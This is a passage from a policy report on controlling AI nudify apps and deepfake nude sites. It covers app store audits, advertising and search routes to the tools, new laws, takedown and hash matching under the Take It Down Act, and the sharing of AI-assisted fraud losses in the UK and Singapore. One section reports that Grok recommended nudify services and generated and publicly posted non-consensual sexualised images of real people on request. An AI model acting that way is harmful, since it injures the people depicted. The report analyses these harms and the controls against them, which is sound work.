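More than half the visits were direct, but controls on discovery might still have prevented some of them, because these figures count visits, not people. A man who finds a site through Google and returns nine times by bookmark adds one visit to search and nine to direct. The direct share therefore suggests that the sites have many regular customers, but it doesn't show how those customers first arrived. Of the other 76 million visits, 53% came from search and 34% from links on other websites.

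Search is probably the main route for newcomers, though the figures don't prove it. The search figures include people who already know a site and type its name into Google. But some people who followed links to a site found those links by searching, because articles recommending nudify tools ranked near the top on Google, Bing and Yahoo. All the figures are estimates from SimilarWeb, a web analytics company.

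The table leaves out phone apps, which most people get from Apple's or Google's store.

### Three tests of the app stores

Apple and Google forbid nudify apps. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, checked their stores three times in 2026, using AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist.

| Test | Apps that could undress or sexualise a woman | Their total downloads | Their total revenue |
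|---|---|---|---|
| January | 102 (47 Apple, 55 Google) | 705 million | $117 million |
| Second test | 38 (18 Apple, 20 Google) | 483 million | $122 million |
| October | 135 different apps | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

The second test, the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, searched the stores for seven terms such as "undress" and "face swap" and tried the first ten apps that came up. About 40% could show a woman nude or scantily clad. The stores' autocomplete suggested search terms that led to more of these apps, and both companies sold advertisements for them. Apple's first result for "deepfake" was an advertisement for an app that put a clothed woman's face on a topless woman's body.

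The October test, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), used four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two at each store. One account at each store had parental controls. The researchers searched for 14 terms and tested the first 15 apps for each term.

Parental controls cut the number of sexualized image apps that a teenage boy's test account could get from Apple's store from 61 to 24, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026). They made no useful difference on Google's store, where the account with controls could get 51 apps and the one without could get 47. The controls rely on age ratings, which are based on what developers say about their own apps. The researchers approved the downloads from a linked parent's account, and a real parent might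 have refused some. The test did not measure how many teenagers use these apps.

### What the $3.9 billion includes

Sherman, who campaigns against nudify apps, describes the $3.9 billion as Apple and Google's revenue. The Tech Transparency Project attributes that revenue to the apps. The stores take a commission on sales, so their share is smaller.

The total also almost certainly includes a great deal of ordinary photo and video editing. The search terms included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", and the figures cover everything people did with an app. The 135 apps averaged about 41 million downloads each. The total also included apps that could add a bikini or lingerie, and the group did not say how many could produce full nudity. Apple disputed the label for some of the editing apps.

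Other estimates are far lower. The second test, which used narrower search terms, found $122 million in lifetime revenue. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, put the nudify economy at up to $36 million a year. The $3.9 billion therefore reflects how widely people use apps that could be misused, and is a very poor measure of the trade in fake nudes.

### Apps that look harmless

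Removing apps that call themselves nudifiers would miss many that can do the same thing. Daffalla and colleagues collected 420 face-swap apps from Apple's and Google's app stores and tested the 155 that worked and let a user combine any two photographs. They tried to put an AI-generated face on an AI-generated nude body, using four pairs of images that varied by sex and skin tone. In 70% of the apps (80% of Apple's and 59% of Google's), nothing stopped them. None of the apps described itself as a nudify app.

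Other developers hide what their apps do. In November 2026 WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites (Sherman counts them all as apps), some of which posed as language tutors or workout coaches. Apple said the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them (Gangwar, 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*). The developers then changed the web page each app loaded.

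Even after that, some users saw only the harmless version. A researcher who took the code apart told WIRED that each newly downloaded app sends a server information such as the user's language and how the user reached the app. The server uses this to choose which version to show (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*). One trigger for the explicit version appeared to be arriving from an advertisement on Facebook or another Meta platform, so an Apple employee who opened the app without clicking the advertisement might see only a workout coach.

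### San Francisco's letters and Apple's new rule

On 16 July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, most of them advertised for face-swapping. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify apps* (2026) reports that Chiu accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfake pornography, arguing that they hosted the apps, processed the payments and took a cut. He gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply, threatened penalties of at least $25,000 per violation and demanded regular reviews to stop replacement apps from appearing.

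Google removed all five apps on its list and said it had suspended hundreds of others. Apple removed three of the eight on its list and told four other developers to fix their apps or have them removed from the store.

The commission gives the stores less reason to act, and Kraakman included weak incentives among the grounds for making a gatekeeper liable. Chiu estimated that the companies had probably earned millions of dollars from these apps, which is trivial for either of them. Bad publicity probably harms them more than losing that money would, but only when someone outside the company finds the apps.

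The stores also earn money indirectly by selling Telegram Stars, a currency used inside the messaging service Telegram. Most of the Telegram bots that make fake nudes accept Stars. Ending those sales would hurt everyone who uses Stars lawfully, so Telegram is a better place to deal with the bots.

Apple changed its rules on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. Its guidelines now explicitly prohibit apps that generate non-consensual intimate images, and it tightened the rule against hidden features. Apple acknowledged that it had already banned both. The WIRED case supports the argument of Tsai, a Mac software developer, that review before publication cannot stop a developer from changing an app afterwards, so Apple can only punish the deception later.

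App stores can also punish honest developers. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's app review, says that since about the middle of 2026 reviewers have been closing developers' accounts for dishonesty without apparent oversight. In his time, a separate fraud team made those decisions. The letter to one AI photo developer cited no app, date or screenshot, although the penalty was losing every app the developer had in the store. Shoemaker's account is one-sided, but a developer who doesn't know what the offence was can't correct it or appeal effectively.

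### Has the control failed, or have the stores barely tried it?

Until mid-2026, app stores seem to have made little effort. Outsiders found the apps with ordinary searches and a few test pictures, and many of the known removals followed their complaints. After the January test, each company removed more than two dozen apps. Together they removed 22 after the second test and 31 during the third.

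When the stores did act on obvious cases, common search terms stopped turning up nudify apps within months. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched both stores for these terms in March 2026 and found numerous apps, but the same searches found none in June. By October both stores blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". Pressure can also change an app without removing it. Two apps that undressed women in January only put them in bikinis by the second test, which is still abusive but less so.

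App stores could run the same test as Daffalla and colleagues on face-swap apps before approving them. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used to make deepfake nudes* reports that 109 of the 155 apps allowed the images and 16 blocked some attempts. The other 30 evidently blocked them all, so a filter is feasible. It would inconvenience lawful users little, since few people need to put a face on a nude body with a phone app.

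Hidden features are a harder problem, and better review before publication would not solve it. The stores would have to test apps after release, including by reaching them through advertisements as customers do. Removing an app from a store also does not stop people who already have it from using it. The apps that Apple and Google removed kept working on the Tech Transparency Project's phones.

Nudify websites would still be available if app stores removed every nudify app. Of the 163 sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach from the UK, two verified that users were adults, 61 asked users to click a button saying they were, and 100 had no age check. A boy who can't find a nudify app in the store can use a website on the same phone. None of these audits measured how many boys do this, so they show that stores can make the apps harder to find but not how much abuse that prevents.

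### Advertisements on Meta and X

Meta promised in June 2025 to crack down on advertisements for nudify tools. It also sued the developer of one, Crush AI, after more than 8,000 advertisements for the service appeared on Facebook and Instagram in two weeks. Indicator found more than 25,000 nudify advertisements on Meta's platforms across all of 2025. That count covers only advertisements that got through, so it doesn't show what share Meta blocked or whether its new measures reduced the number.

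Indicator traced at least 4,431 advertisements that had appeared since 4 December to just 13 websites and six apps, an average of more than 230 each. It would therefore make sense for Meta to block those websites and apps as well as individual advertisements.

Advertisers have made that difficult. Patane, in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the network analysis firm Graphika, describes what they did between August 2025 and March 2026:

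- They replaced words like "undress" with hints such as "spicy" or "naughty", beside pictures with black boxes or blurring.
- They used many web addresses for one service. In one case, 20 Facebook pages advertised ten addresses that led to identical sites.
- They set up some sites to show automated checkers a harmless page and human visitors the real one.
- They ran the advertisements from pages with invented names and stock photographs. One network of pages promoted four services, which suggests that someone was running it for hire.

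On X, Patane found about 45,000 accounts, very probably automated, that had promoted a single service in more than 74,000 posts since April 2025. Those figures exaggerate the campaign's reach. Patane examined the ten busiest accounts in one week and found that their posts got little or no response. A few promotional posts get much more, including one on X that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found with more than 33,500 likes, replies and other reactions.

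Promoters keep looking for new ways to reach customers because the sites pay them. One site offers promoters up to 40% of the revenue from customers they bring in and claims to have paid out $2.6 million, though Patane could not verify that figure. If a platform blocks one promoter, others still have the same financial incentive to try.

Banning display advertising for these tools would probably achieve more than its 2.7% share of visits suggests. Indicator found that advertisements on Meta mostly promoted smaller services, while the most popular ones relied more on adult websites, content creators and repeat customers. Some advertisements led to an intermediate page, so SimilarWeb may have counted those visits as links from other websites. Advertisements were especially important to the network that WIRED uncovered, because clicking one could unlock the explicit version of an app. By blocking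 them, Meta could cut off this route to the explicit version, which Apple and Google's reviewers could not do. Fraudsters also buy advertisements on these platforms, but their victims are the people who click.

### Search results

Search engines made nudify tools easy to find. In an audit cited by Ding and colleagues, every search for "deepnude", "nudify" and "undress app" on Google, Yahoo and Bing produced a route to a tool within the first 20 results. In later searches by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, links appeared on the first page of results on all three search engines. Some were in articles on unrelated websites, including one about crochet.

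By contrast, when the institute asked six chatbots for a list of nudify apps, all six refused, although Patane found Grok recommending such services in replies on X. A search engine could similarly leave the tools out of its results, or rank them so low that few people would see them.

If search engines demoted these tools, promoters would try to get round it, as they already exploit the way search engines rank pages. Patane found advertisements for nudify services in PDF files that someone had planted on university and government websites, including Harvard Business School's. Search engines tend to rank such sites highly. Other promoters had a chatbot write dozens of articles designed to appear near the top of Google's results. A search engine would therefore have to keep demoting both the tools and the pages that recommend them.

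Legal sales rose when search engines removed pirate links, which suggests that demotion can change behaviour. But people who can't find a pirated film can buy it legally, while a fake nude made without consent has no lawful version, so we can't use the rise in sales to estimate how much abuse demotion would prevent.

The traffic figures suggest that if people could no longer reach the ten leading sites through search, the sites would immediately lose at most about a quarter of their visits, plus any from recommendation pages that people find by searching. Direct visits might also decline over the following months as fewer newcomers became regular customers.

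Demotion would also be fairer to lawful users than blocking the word "nudify", as Google does in its app store. Someone who types that word into a web search may be a parent, a journalist or a girl who has just learned that a classmate used one of these tools on her. Google could remove the tools from the results and still show them news coverage and advice.

### Laws against supplying the tools

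Stores and advertising platforms would have a clearer duty if supplying a nudify tool were itself illegal. Three jurisdictions moved in that direction in 2026:

| Place | What the law does | Date | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Makes it a crime to provide a nudification tool | Royal assent on 29 April 2026 | The Institute for Strategic Dialogue considered it too early to judge |
| Minnesota | Bans nudify services, with fines of $500,000 per violation for companies | In force from 1 August 2026 | A judge refused xAI's request to suspend it |
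| European Union | Bans AI nudification tools | In force from the first week of December 2026 | Too recent to assess |

Since 6 February 2026, it has also been an offence in the UK to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. That law applies to users, while the three laws in the table are aimed at suppliers.

The effect of these laws will depend partly on what counts as a nudify tool. A face-swap app that never mentions nudity might fall outside a law like Tennessee's, which covers software designed to make such images. Arkansas's test, whether a provider had reasonable safeguards, fits these apps better. Daffalla and colleagues favour requiring safety filters in any image editor that people could misuse this way. They found few legal means of restricting such software in the United States, so much of that task falls to Apple and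 Google.

Banning the tools also leaves open what an app store must do to find them. Britain's Online Safety Act requires social networks and search engines, but not app stores, to assess the risk of illegal content. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue wants ministers to extend the Act to app stores, and points to the EU, where Apple and Google publish risk assessments of their stores under the Digital Services Act. The institute also notes that the ten leading nudify tools were available in the EU, but these are websites, which app stores don't control, so their availability is weak evidence against the European approach.

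Stores are also much easier to hold to account than the people who run the tools. The institute identified 14 companies behind the sites it studied, and none was registered in a single country with transparent ownership. One of the busiest sites had a company in England, at an address that included a house in Norwich, and another in Belize, while its terms of service specified Estonian law. A regulator might spend years pursuing such a business and never collect a fine, whereas Apple and Google have known addresses and plenty of money. San Francisco sued 16 undressing websites in 2024 and later wrote to the stores.

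## Does removing images after a report protect the people in them?

Once someone has posted a fake nude, controls on models, apps and payments come too late for that image. The woman in it can still ask the website to take it down, and since May 2026 American law has required most platforms to do so within 48 hours. Removal limits how many people see the image, but normally begins only after someone has found and reported it.

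### What the Take It Down Act requires

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is the main American law on removal. One of its two parts makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people online without their consent. For an AI-made image of an adult, which the Act calls a "digital forgery", prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knowingly published it without consent and either meant to cause or did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm. The offence does not cover matters of public concern or anything the person shown had voluntarily exposed in public or commercially. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child. Threatening to publish a fake is also a crime.

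Some abuse falls outside this offence. It doesn't cover someone who makes a fake but doesn't share it. It also excludes crude fakes, because an image counts as a forgery only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one. A defendant might argue that a prominent "AI-generated" label also stops an image from counting as a forgery. The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law that, broadly, requires nudity or sexual activity, so a picture of a colleague edited to show her in a bikini would probably not count.

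The other part, the removal duty, covers both real and fake images. The person depicted, or someone acting for her, sends the platform a signed request. The request must identify the image, state her good-faith belief that it is non-consensual and give contact details. Within 48 hours, the platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host users' content, and to any whose regular business includes publishing non-consensual intimate images. Email, broadband providers and sites that mostly publish material they select themselves are exempt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. The FTC (2026) counts messaging services among the platforms covered and can seek $53,088 for each violation. The Act does not give victims a right to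 sue platforms.

### Enforcement so far

Prosecutors could use the criminal offence as soon as the President signed the Act in May 2025. The first person convicted under it, James Strahler of Ohio, pleaded guilty in April 2026, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which campaigned for the law. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that Strahler received 15 years. His crimes also included threats of violence and posting images to a child abuse site, so the sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for a single deepfake.

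In June 2026, the United States made its first seizure under the Act, taking the domain names of a site that published fakes of famous women. The site held hundreds of thousands of images and videos, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had reported the site, and French police arrested someone in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. The arrest may matter more than the loss of the domain names, since websites often return when their operators remain free.

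The FTC has mostly sent letters and does not appear to have sued a platform yet. Before the removal duty took effect, it reminded large companies such as Meta, Apple and X of their obligations. It also warned 12 nudify companies that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no process for removal requests. These companies could resolve that complaint by adding a request form and honouring the requests, and still sell fake nudes. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained to victims how to complain about platforms that miss the deadline.

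Little is known about how well platforms comply. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms between 12 and 19 May and found a way to report fake intimate images on all but Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's required an account, which a victim may not have. Indicator did not test whether reports led to removal. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reports that advocates still could not tell how platforms decide what to remove. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, accept or miss.

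### Fifty fake nudes on X

The best test of removal predates the duty. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues posted AI-made nudes on X in 2024 and reported them in two ways. They generated pictures of five women and used facial recognition and image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They then created ten accounts and posted all five pictures from each, making 50 posts.

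The researchers reported the posts from five accounts under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. They reported the other 25 posts as copyright violations under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a federal law that makes platforms remove infringing material promptly.

| | Reported as non-consensual nudity | Reported as copyright violation |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
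| Removed within 21 days | 0 | 25 |
| Average time to removal | – | 20.3 hours |
| Action against the five accounts | None | All temporarily suspended |

X handled the copyright reports in batches, so these were not 25 independent decisions, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. The test was also limited to one platform and to pictures of young white women. The posts averaged about eight views each, and X might have acted sooner on an image that thousands of people were looking at.

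Most victims of deepfakes cannot use the faster route, a copyright complaint under the DMCA. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Law of One's Own* that the DMCA was designed to protect copyright holders. Copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, and the woman depicted has no obvious claim to a fake that someone else generated. X also passes the complainant's name and street address to the person who posted the image, who may be the man she is trying to avoid.

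The Take It Down Act gives reports of intimate images their own legal force, and X now has a reporting option that names the Act. The audit gives reason to expect faster removals, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of it since May 2026. In an interview for Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (2026), Qiwei Li, the audit's lead author, concluded that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't". That pressure will weaken if platforms come to think the FTC will not enforce the Act.

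### How hash matching finds copies

Before the main audit, Li and colleagues tested whether a copyright report on one picture would also remove its duplicates. The duplicates stayed up, even when the same account had posted both, so a victim would have had to find and report every copy.

Hash matching can do much of that work automatically. StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets people start the process without giving anyone the image:

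1. The person selects the image on her own phone or computer.
2. Software on that device calculates the image's hash, or fingerprint. The image stays on the device.
3. StopNCII receives the hash and adds it to a list that it shares with participating companies, which have included Meta, TikTok, Reddit and Bumble.
4. Each company calculates hashes for images on its own service and compares them with the list.
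5. If one matches, the company checks the image against its rules and can remove or block it.

A victim can do this before anyone posts the image, for example when a former boyfriend threatens to post it, so it is one of the few ways removal can work as prevention.

Some copies escape because editing a picture can change its hash too much for the software to match it. Suppose the software shrinks a picture to an 8 × 8 grid of grey squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each that is darker, which gives a simple hash of 64 digits. Saving the picture at lower quality might change two or three digits, while two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32. A company could treat any two pictures that differ in eight or fewer digits as a match. But cropping the picture or flipping it left to right could change 20 digits. If the company raised its limit to catch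 those copies, it would also flag more unrelated pictures.

Real systems use longer hashes and better calculations but involve the same choice. Li and colleagues call hashing a partial solution because people can edit an image and upload it again. The Act's duty to remove copies is even narrower because it covers only known identical ones.

With AI, a man whose fake is blocked can make another from the same clothed photograph, with a different pose or background, and its hash won't match the first one's. The woman also needs a copy of the fake to calculate its hash, but she may have only heard about it from a friend. Platforms that have not joined, including most sites dedicated to deepfakes, don't check the list.

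### How much exposure removal prevents

Removal reduces the reward for posting an image if it is fast and reliable enough that posters can expect few people to see the image. Posters currently have little reason to expect this. Li and colleagues cite research that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours, so a platform can meet the 48-hour deadline and still remove an image after attention has peaked.

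Suppose an image would get 1,000 total views, with 500 on the first day and half as many on each day after that. If the woman in it reports it after a day and the platform takes the full 48 hours to remove it, the image will already have had 875 views. If the platform removes it immediately, it will have had 500. A hash match that blocks the upload would prevent all 1,000. Some views also do more harm than others. Removal might still stop an employer from finding the picture years later, but it can't undo the harm if her classmates saw it on the first morning.

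Victims can take much longer than a day to discover an image, and may learn of it from a friend, a stranger or a chance search. Indicator points out that many fakes circulate in private groups and disappearing messages that the victim cannot see. The Act covers messaging services, but that is little help to victims who don't know there is anything to report. The Act also leaves victims to search for the images and report them again on each new site, a burden that Li says policymakers should address next.

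Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) observe in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making a deepfake and posting it used to be separate steps. When a user asks Grok for an image in a public reply on X, Grok generates and publishes it in one step, so nobody has a chance to intervene before it is posted.

Researchers collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after X had announced its restrictions. They examined roughly 50,000 in which Grok had produced an image. About 1,500 of these, or 3%, contained a sexualised image of a real person that the researchers judged non-consensual. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals.

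This is probably an underestimate for the sampled conversations, because the images in another 1,436 were no longer available, and X or its users may have deleted the worst ones. But the researchers' definition is broader than the Act's. Only 42% of the abusive conversations involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, and in many the user asked for a more revealing outfit. The Act might not give victims the right to have images of them in such outfits removed.

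### The British duty to assess risk first

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to act before anyone complains. They must assess how their users might encounter illegal content and then reduce that risk. For intimate images, a platform could check uploads against hashes of known images or change a feature that people use for abuse.

| | Take It Down Act | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
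| What triggers the duty | A request about a particular image | Running a service within the Act's scope |
| What the platform must do | Remove the image within 48 hours and look for identical copies | Assess the risk of illegal content and reduce it |
| Who enforces it | The FTC | Ofcom |
| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

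The British approach suits AI-made images better in principle, because a platform can reduce the risk before an image is made. A serious assessment of Grok would have covered what users might do with a tool that edits strangers' photographs in public. But companies write these assessments themselves, and a regulator must judge a whole system, which takes longer than checking whether one image is still online. X left Grok out of the assessments it wrote under the EU's similar duty, and Ofcom has yet to decide its case against X.

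Smaller sites are harder to influence. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that Ofcom required illegal-content risk assessments by March 2025 and has sent formal demands for information to 4chan and one of the two pornography sites in their study. They found no evidence of removals on any of the three sites in data through September 2025. The American removal duty had not yet begun, so these results are a poor test of it, but they suggest that a duty to assess risk achieves little by itself on sites that welcome the material.

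### False reports and wrongful removal

A short deadline gives platforms little time to check a report. The DMCA lets the person who posted the material send a counter-notice and have it restored, but the Take It Down Act has no such process, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out. The Act also protects platforms from liability if they remove a lawful image in good faith.

These rules make removal the safer choice for a platform even when a report looks doubtful. If a moderator thinks there is a 5% chance that ignoring a request will lead to the full $53,088 penalty, the expected cost is about $2,650, far more than a platform earns from an ordinary post. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the result is a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. She fears that people will use false reports against transgender people, sex workers who post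 their own pictures, and political speech. President Trump added to the concern about political speech when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too." Pfefferkorn also expects the FTC to be gentler with platforms close to the administration, particularly X.

The audit on X also gives critics some support. The researchers filed the copyright reports as women who did not exist, using random addresses, yet X removed every image and suspended the accounts. A malicious person could presumably use false reports to get a real performer's images removed and account suspended.

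Supporters of the Act are more worried about abusive images that stay up. Before it passed, a platform could ignore a victim's report without legal penalty, as X did in 25 of 25 cases. Each day a platform spends checking a report is another day on which people can see and copy the image. NCOSE hopes the FTC will hold many more technology companies to account. It also wants the DEFIANCE Act to become law, which would let victims sue the people who distribute these images.

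Both concerns are reasonable. There is no public data on how often platforms have removed lawful images under the Act. An article in Tech Policy Press calls on companies to disclose more about how they respond to complaints and to use that information to improve their decisions. Congress could require this without changing the deadline.

It could also add an appeal in which the platform keeps the image down until whoever posted it shows that the person depicted consented. Under the DMCA, by contrast, the platform restores the material after about two weeks unless the person who complained goes to court, which would help an anonymous abuser. A sex worker could show consent for her own pictures fairly easily, although she might lose income while she waited.

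## Who should bear the losses from AI-assisted fraud?

Victims of fraud can be repaid, unlike victims of fake nudes, who can't undo the views the images have already had. Governments therefore have to decide who pays when fraud controls fail, and their decision affects how hard companies try to prevent further scams.

### Why it was the customer's loss

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal deceives someone into sending a bank transfer, for example by phoning in a cloned voice to beg for bail money or by offering a fake investment. The money often goes to a "mule" account, whose owner lets criminals use it.

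If a thief steals a password and makes a transfer, a British bank normally has to refund the customer because the customer never agreed to the payment. A victim of authorised push payment (APP) fraud does agree to the payment, and a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customers' instructions. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in *Philipp v Barclays* in 2023, holding that the bank had no general duty to question a clear order from its customer. The customer, Fiona Philipp, had sent £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates on a fraudster's instructions.

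By 2023, many large banks had signed a voluntary refund code. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the British payments regulator commissioned, reports that members refunded 68% of their customers' losses that year, while other firms refunded 17%. The 17% figure excludes TSB, which guaranteed refunds without joining the code.

### How much of this fraud involves AI?

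Nobody knows how much authorised push payment (APP) fraud involves AI. British banks sort these frauds into eight types by the story the criminal told, and none of the types shows whether the criminal used AI. A bank sees the payment but not the call or advert that led to it. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) reports that the banks' trade association blames AI for a "lower barrier for entry", but this is the association's judgement rather than a measurement.

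The figures for the eight types of fraud offer indirect evidence of AI's role. A cloned voice should be especially useful to someone posing as a chief executive or a bank's fraud team, but UK Finance reports that losses to fake chief executives fell by 53% in 2025, to £5.6 million, and losses to people posing as police or bank staff fell by 18%, to £55.5 million. Losses to investment scams rose by 40%, to £221.5 million. Fake videos of celebrities may have contributed, but so may ordinary adverts. The figures show no sign of a surge in British impersonation fraud caused by voice cloning, although losses might have fallen further without it.

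### Four ways to divide the responsibility

| Scheme | Banks | Telecoms companies | Online platforms | When victims get money back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK refund rules, in force since October 2024 | Refund eligible victims; the sending and receiving banks pay half each | None | None | In most eligible cases, even if neither bank made a mistake |
| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024 | Send alerts, delay risky account changes, watch for fraud | Block texts from unauthorised senders or with known phishing links | None | If the bank or telecoms company failed in a duty |
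| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed in February 2025 | Prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams | The same | The same, for social networks, search advertising and messaging | If a company broke its duties |
| EU Payment Services Regulation, provisionally agreed in November 2025 | Check payees' names, monitor payments, refund victims of criminals posing as their bank | Cooperate with banks against fraud | Remove fraud they know about, check that financial advertisers are authorised | From the bank, which can recover the money from a platform that ignored a warning |

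The British rules come closest to automatic refunds. They cover payments between UK accounts by individuals, charities and very small businesses, but not payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. The sending bank must normally refund the customer within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct an excess of up to £100. It can refuse if the customer was grossly careless. If a vulnerability made it harder for the customer to resist the scam, the bank cannot deduct the excess or refuse the claim for carelessness. Platforms have separate duties under the Online Safety Act but do not contribute to refunds.

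Singapore's scheme covers "unauthorised transactions arising from phishing scams", according to *Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams* (2023), a consultation page from the IMDA, the country's telecoms regulator. It therefore excludes customers who were deceived into sending the money themselves. Goh and Tok note in *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* that the authorities added fraud surveillance to the banks' duties after the consultation.

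The Australian and European laws both cover platforms. Australia's law allows fines of more than A$50 million against a company, but its duties apply to an industry only after the government designates that industry. Most of the European regulation's rules take effect only after a long transition period. In June 2026 Britain was still the only country that required refunds for APP fraud, according to Seers, a Reuters journalist.

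### A £10,000 scam in Britain and Singapore

Suppose a British woman gets a call in what sounds like her son's voice and sends £10,000 to a money mule's account at another bank. The table covers the case where neither bank recovers any of the money or pays more than the rules require.

| Circumstances | Her bank pays | The mule's bank pays | She loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her bank applies the full excess | £4,950 | £4,950 | £100 |
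| She was vulnerable to the scam | £5,000 | £5,000 | £0 |
| She was grossly careless | £0 | £0 | £10,000 |
| The mule's account was abroad | £0 | £0 | £10,000 |

If a woman in Singapore got the same call, she would receive nothing under the framework, because she made the transfer herself. In the nearest case it does cover, she follows a link in a text message that seems to come from her bank and types her password into a fake website. The thief then uses the password to take the equivalent of £10,000.

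The authorities then assign the loss in an order they call a waterfall. According to Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams* (2023), the bank pays the full loss if it failed in a duty, the telecoms company pays if only it failed, and the customer bears the full loss if neither failed.

| Who failed in a duty | The bank pays | The telecoms company pays | She loses |
|---|---|---|---|
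| The bank, or both companies | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Only the telecoms company | £0 | £10,000 | £0 |
| Neither | £0 | £0 | £10,000 |

The Asian Banker's *MAS and IMDA consult on shared framework against phishing* explains that the bank is first in line to bear losses because Singapore's authorities regard it as the gatekeeper for money leaving an account, while telecoms companies play a supporting role.

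The two schemes give companies different incentives. A Singaporean bank can avoid the cost of a phishing scam by carrying out every duty on the list, even if the scam still succeeds. A British bank pays unless an exception applies, so it gains from any measure that prevents scams, including ones the regulator never thought of. But it also pays for scams it had no realistic way to detect.

### Did British fraud fall?

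The two main sources seem to disagree. The banks' own figures, from UK Finance and, for 2026, Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), show losses rising:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 232,427 | 231,474 | 248,070 | 138,345 |
| Losses | £459.7m | £484.0m | £576.4m | £316.0m |
| Returned to victims | £287.3m (62%) | £271.7m (56%) | £354.3m (61%) | £205.7m (65%) |

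Frontier Economics, however, estimated that losses on domestic transfers in the first year of the rules were 21% below their 2023 level, a fall of £73 million a year.

Much of the difference arises because the banks count a scam when they close the claim, while Frontier Economics counted it when the money left the account. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them, so many of the claims in the 2025 figures must be for payments made before the rules began. Investment scams account for £114 million of the £117 million rise between 2023 and 2025. The banks' figures also include businesses and overseas transfers, which the evaluation left out.

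This explanation fits 2026 less well. Losses in the first half were 22% higher than a year earlier, and by then more of the investment claims would concern payments made under the new rules. Losses to advance-fee scams, in which the victim pays a deposit or fee for something that never arrives, rose by 73%, and victims usually notice these sooner than investment scams. The fall that Frontier Economics measured in the first year may therefore not have lasted.

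As with chip-and-PIN, there was no comparison group to show whether the rules caused the first-year fall. The best evidence is that firms with more to lose improved more. The five firms that had received the most stolen money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of this difference would probably have appeared anyway, because firms with unusually bad figures tend to move back towards the average. But firms said in interviews that the rules had changed their behaviour. One described a review led by its chief executive, after which it began to hold risky payments and monitor incoming money more closely. It called the refund requirement "the main driver behind the investment".

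### How much do victims get back?

The share of losses that banks refund depends on which losses are counted. The Payment Systems Regulator, or PSR (2026), reports that banks refunded 88% of the money lost in eligible claims in the first 18 months. Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 were in scope. Frontier Economics used a broader measure and found that the refunded share of all confirmed losses on domestic transfers rose from 54% to 65%. In the banks' figures, which are broader still, the share was about the same in 2025 as in 2023.

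A victim's chances of a refund also depend heavily on the bank. Banks refunded between 21% and 94% of losses, although differences in record-keeping explain part of that gap. One bank rejected more than a quarter of its claims because it judged the victim careless, while others never rejected a claim for that reason. Banks classed between 2% and 38% of claimants as vulnerable.

### Did the fraud move elsewhere?

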